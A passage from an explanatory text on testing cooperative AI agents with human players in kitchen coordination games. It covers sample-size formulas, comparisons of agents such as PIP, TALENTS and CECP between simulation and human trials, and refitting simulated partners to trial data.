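After working with each agent, people can answer a questionnaire about things the score doesn't measure, such as frustration or trust. Counts of particular events can help explain both the score and the answers. For example, the state-blocking study counted how often players' movements were blocked per delivery and separately asked players how fluent the teamwork felt.

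### How many people to recruit

When each person plays with both agents, the number needed depends on how much the difference between a person's two scores varies. If scores with either agent have a standard deviation σ across people, and the two scores have a correlation of *r*, then the variance of the difference is

$$\sigma_d^2=2\sigma^2(1-r),$$

and the number of people needed to detect a true difference of δ is about

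$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With σ = 30, *r* = 0.6 and δ = 10, the variance is 720 and the trial needs 57 people. If the developer expects to exclude 15% of them, it needs to recruit 68. If each person were paired with only one agent, the trial would need 142 people per agent, or 284 in total.

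Halving the difference to 5 points raises the number of people needed from 57 to 226. Comparing the new agent with three others also requires more people, because each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk by three changes 1.96 to 2.39 and raises the number from 57 to 76. The 80% chance then applies to each comparison separately, so the chance of detecting all three differences is lower.

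A trial needs far more people to detect a small difference between agents than a large one, as the PIP results show. People averaged 476.0 points with PIP, 370.4 with GOAT (Chaudhary and colleagues' agent) and 355.7 with GAMMA. The published standard errors imply standard deviations of 150 to 184 points across people. If a person's scores with two agents have a correlation of 0.5, about 17 people would be enough to detect PIP's lead over GAMMA. Detecting the 15-point difference between GOAT and GAMMA would take about 870 people, so a trial with 66 can't settle which of those two is better.

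### Whether the simulated leaders also led with people

Strouse and colleagues used simulated partners to decide what to test with people. Their agent delivered 10.6 soups with the human proxy, but only 4.7 when trained without the earlier, less skilled versions of each partner. Increasing the number of self-play partners from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6. Using 128 partners raised them only to 10.8, so the team chose 32. With people, the chosen agent delivered significantly more soups than every alternative, including the version trained without the less skilled partners.

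TALENTS also led in both tests. With simulated partners in four kitchens, it averaged 431 points, compared with 323 for GAMMA and 195 for a plain best response. With people, it also scored significantly higher than both. It may suit people partly because it can follow a partner who changes strategy. It keeps a weight for each type of partner and raises the weights of the types that best predicted the partner's last action. It then spreads a small share of the total weight evenly across all the types.

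Suppose there are two types, and each action is four times as likely under the partner's current type as under the other. After 20 actions without redistribution, the weight of the other type is about one trillionth. If the partner then switches, the agent needs more than 20 further actions to favor the new type. If it redistributes 10% of the weight after every action, it needs only two. The researchers confirmed the benefit in simulation by replacing the partner halfway through a game, but the human trial didn't test redistribution separately.

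PIP scored 28% to 159% higher than GAMMA with simulated partners, depending on the kitchen, and 34% higher with people. The absolute scores are a poor basis for a transfer gap, which would be negative because PIP's best average was 249 with simulated partners and 476 with people. Yang and colleagues had given the simulated partners strong preferences, such as a dislike of washing plates, to make them varied. PIP's higher score with people therefore doesn't mean that it gained skill.

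CECP had the highest average score both with human proxies and with people. To compare the agents' scores with people, Zhang and colleagues used a test that treats each agent's games as though different people had played them. That choice gives up the main advantage of having everyone play with every agent, but CECP's lead was still significant.

We can't tell from these four successes how often the agent that scores best in simulation will also score best with people. Each group was testing its own method, and researchers are probably less likely to publish a trial in which their new agent lost. Averages can also hide exceptions, such as the kitchen with precise roles, where the plain best response scored 70 points in simulation and TALENTS scored 28.

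People's opinions didn't always follow the scores. In the Fictitious Co-Play trial, participants preferred the agent trained with a behaviour-cloned partner to one trained in a population of learning agents, although the two didn't differ significantly in deliveries. TALENTS outscored GAMMA, but on fluency and trust it significantly beat only the plain best response. In the PIP trial, GOAT scored slightly higher than GAMMA but received lower average ratings in all six questionnaire categories. PIP led in both score and ratings, and 48 of the 66 participants ranked it first.

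None of these agents trained with a cognitive model of a person. Their partners were mostly other trained agents or models that imitate such agents, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, a fuller account of TALENTS, describes a training method that explicitly avoids human data. The trials therefore provide no evidence that cognitive-model partners work, but they do provide a baseline for judging them. For example, a developer who builds a partner with a limited memory should test whether an agent trained with it does better with people than Fictitious Co-Play or CECP does.

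### Using the trial to improve the simulator

A trial also produces recordings of people responding to the agent, which earlier data often lack. The developer can fit the model's parameters to each person by minimising the cross-entropy, as in behaviour cloning. For each recorded action, the model should receive everything the person had seen by then, including what the agent did, so the recordings must include each player's view of the task and when each action happened.

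It is best to fit the model to about two thirds of the participants and hold out the rest for checking. The developer can then pair the agents from the trial with the refitted partner and compare their scores with those of the held-out participants. If the simulated cook is still too fast at every reaction time setting, the model probably lacks something else, such as the time people spend deciding what to do.

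Refitting the simulated partner can shrink the transfer gap without improving the agent's score with people. Suppose agent A scores 100 with the original partner, 72 with the refitted one, and 70 with people. Refitting then cuts the gap from 30 to 2, but the agent itself hasn't changed. People benefit only if the developer trains a new agent with the refitted partner and that agent scores higher with them.

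A second group of people has to test the new agent, because the simulator now reflects the first group. In the corridor game, suppose 55% of all people keep right, but 14 of the 20 participants in the trial do. By chance, 14 or more would keep right in about 13% of trials this size. An agent refitted to these participants keeps right and would get past 70% of them, but only 55% of new people. The original participants have also practiced the task and may expect the new agent to behave like the old one.

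*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) recorded 96 people playing with one another and ran its human-AI experiment with 24 different people, using the same balance of sex and age in both groups. Those 24 people played in fixed teams of three, and teammates affect one another's results, so the experiment provides closer to 8 independent results than 24.

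The second trial should also include the old agent. Suppose people score 70 with the old agent in the first trial and 76 with the new one in the second. If the second group would have scored 75 with the old agent, only 1 point of the 6-point gain comes from the new agent, and the other 5 come from recruiting better players.
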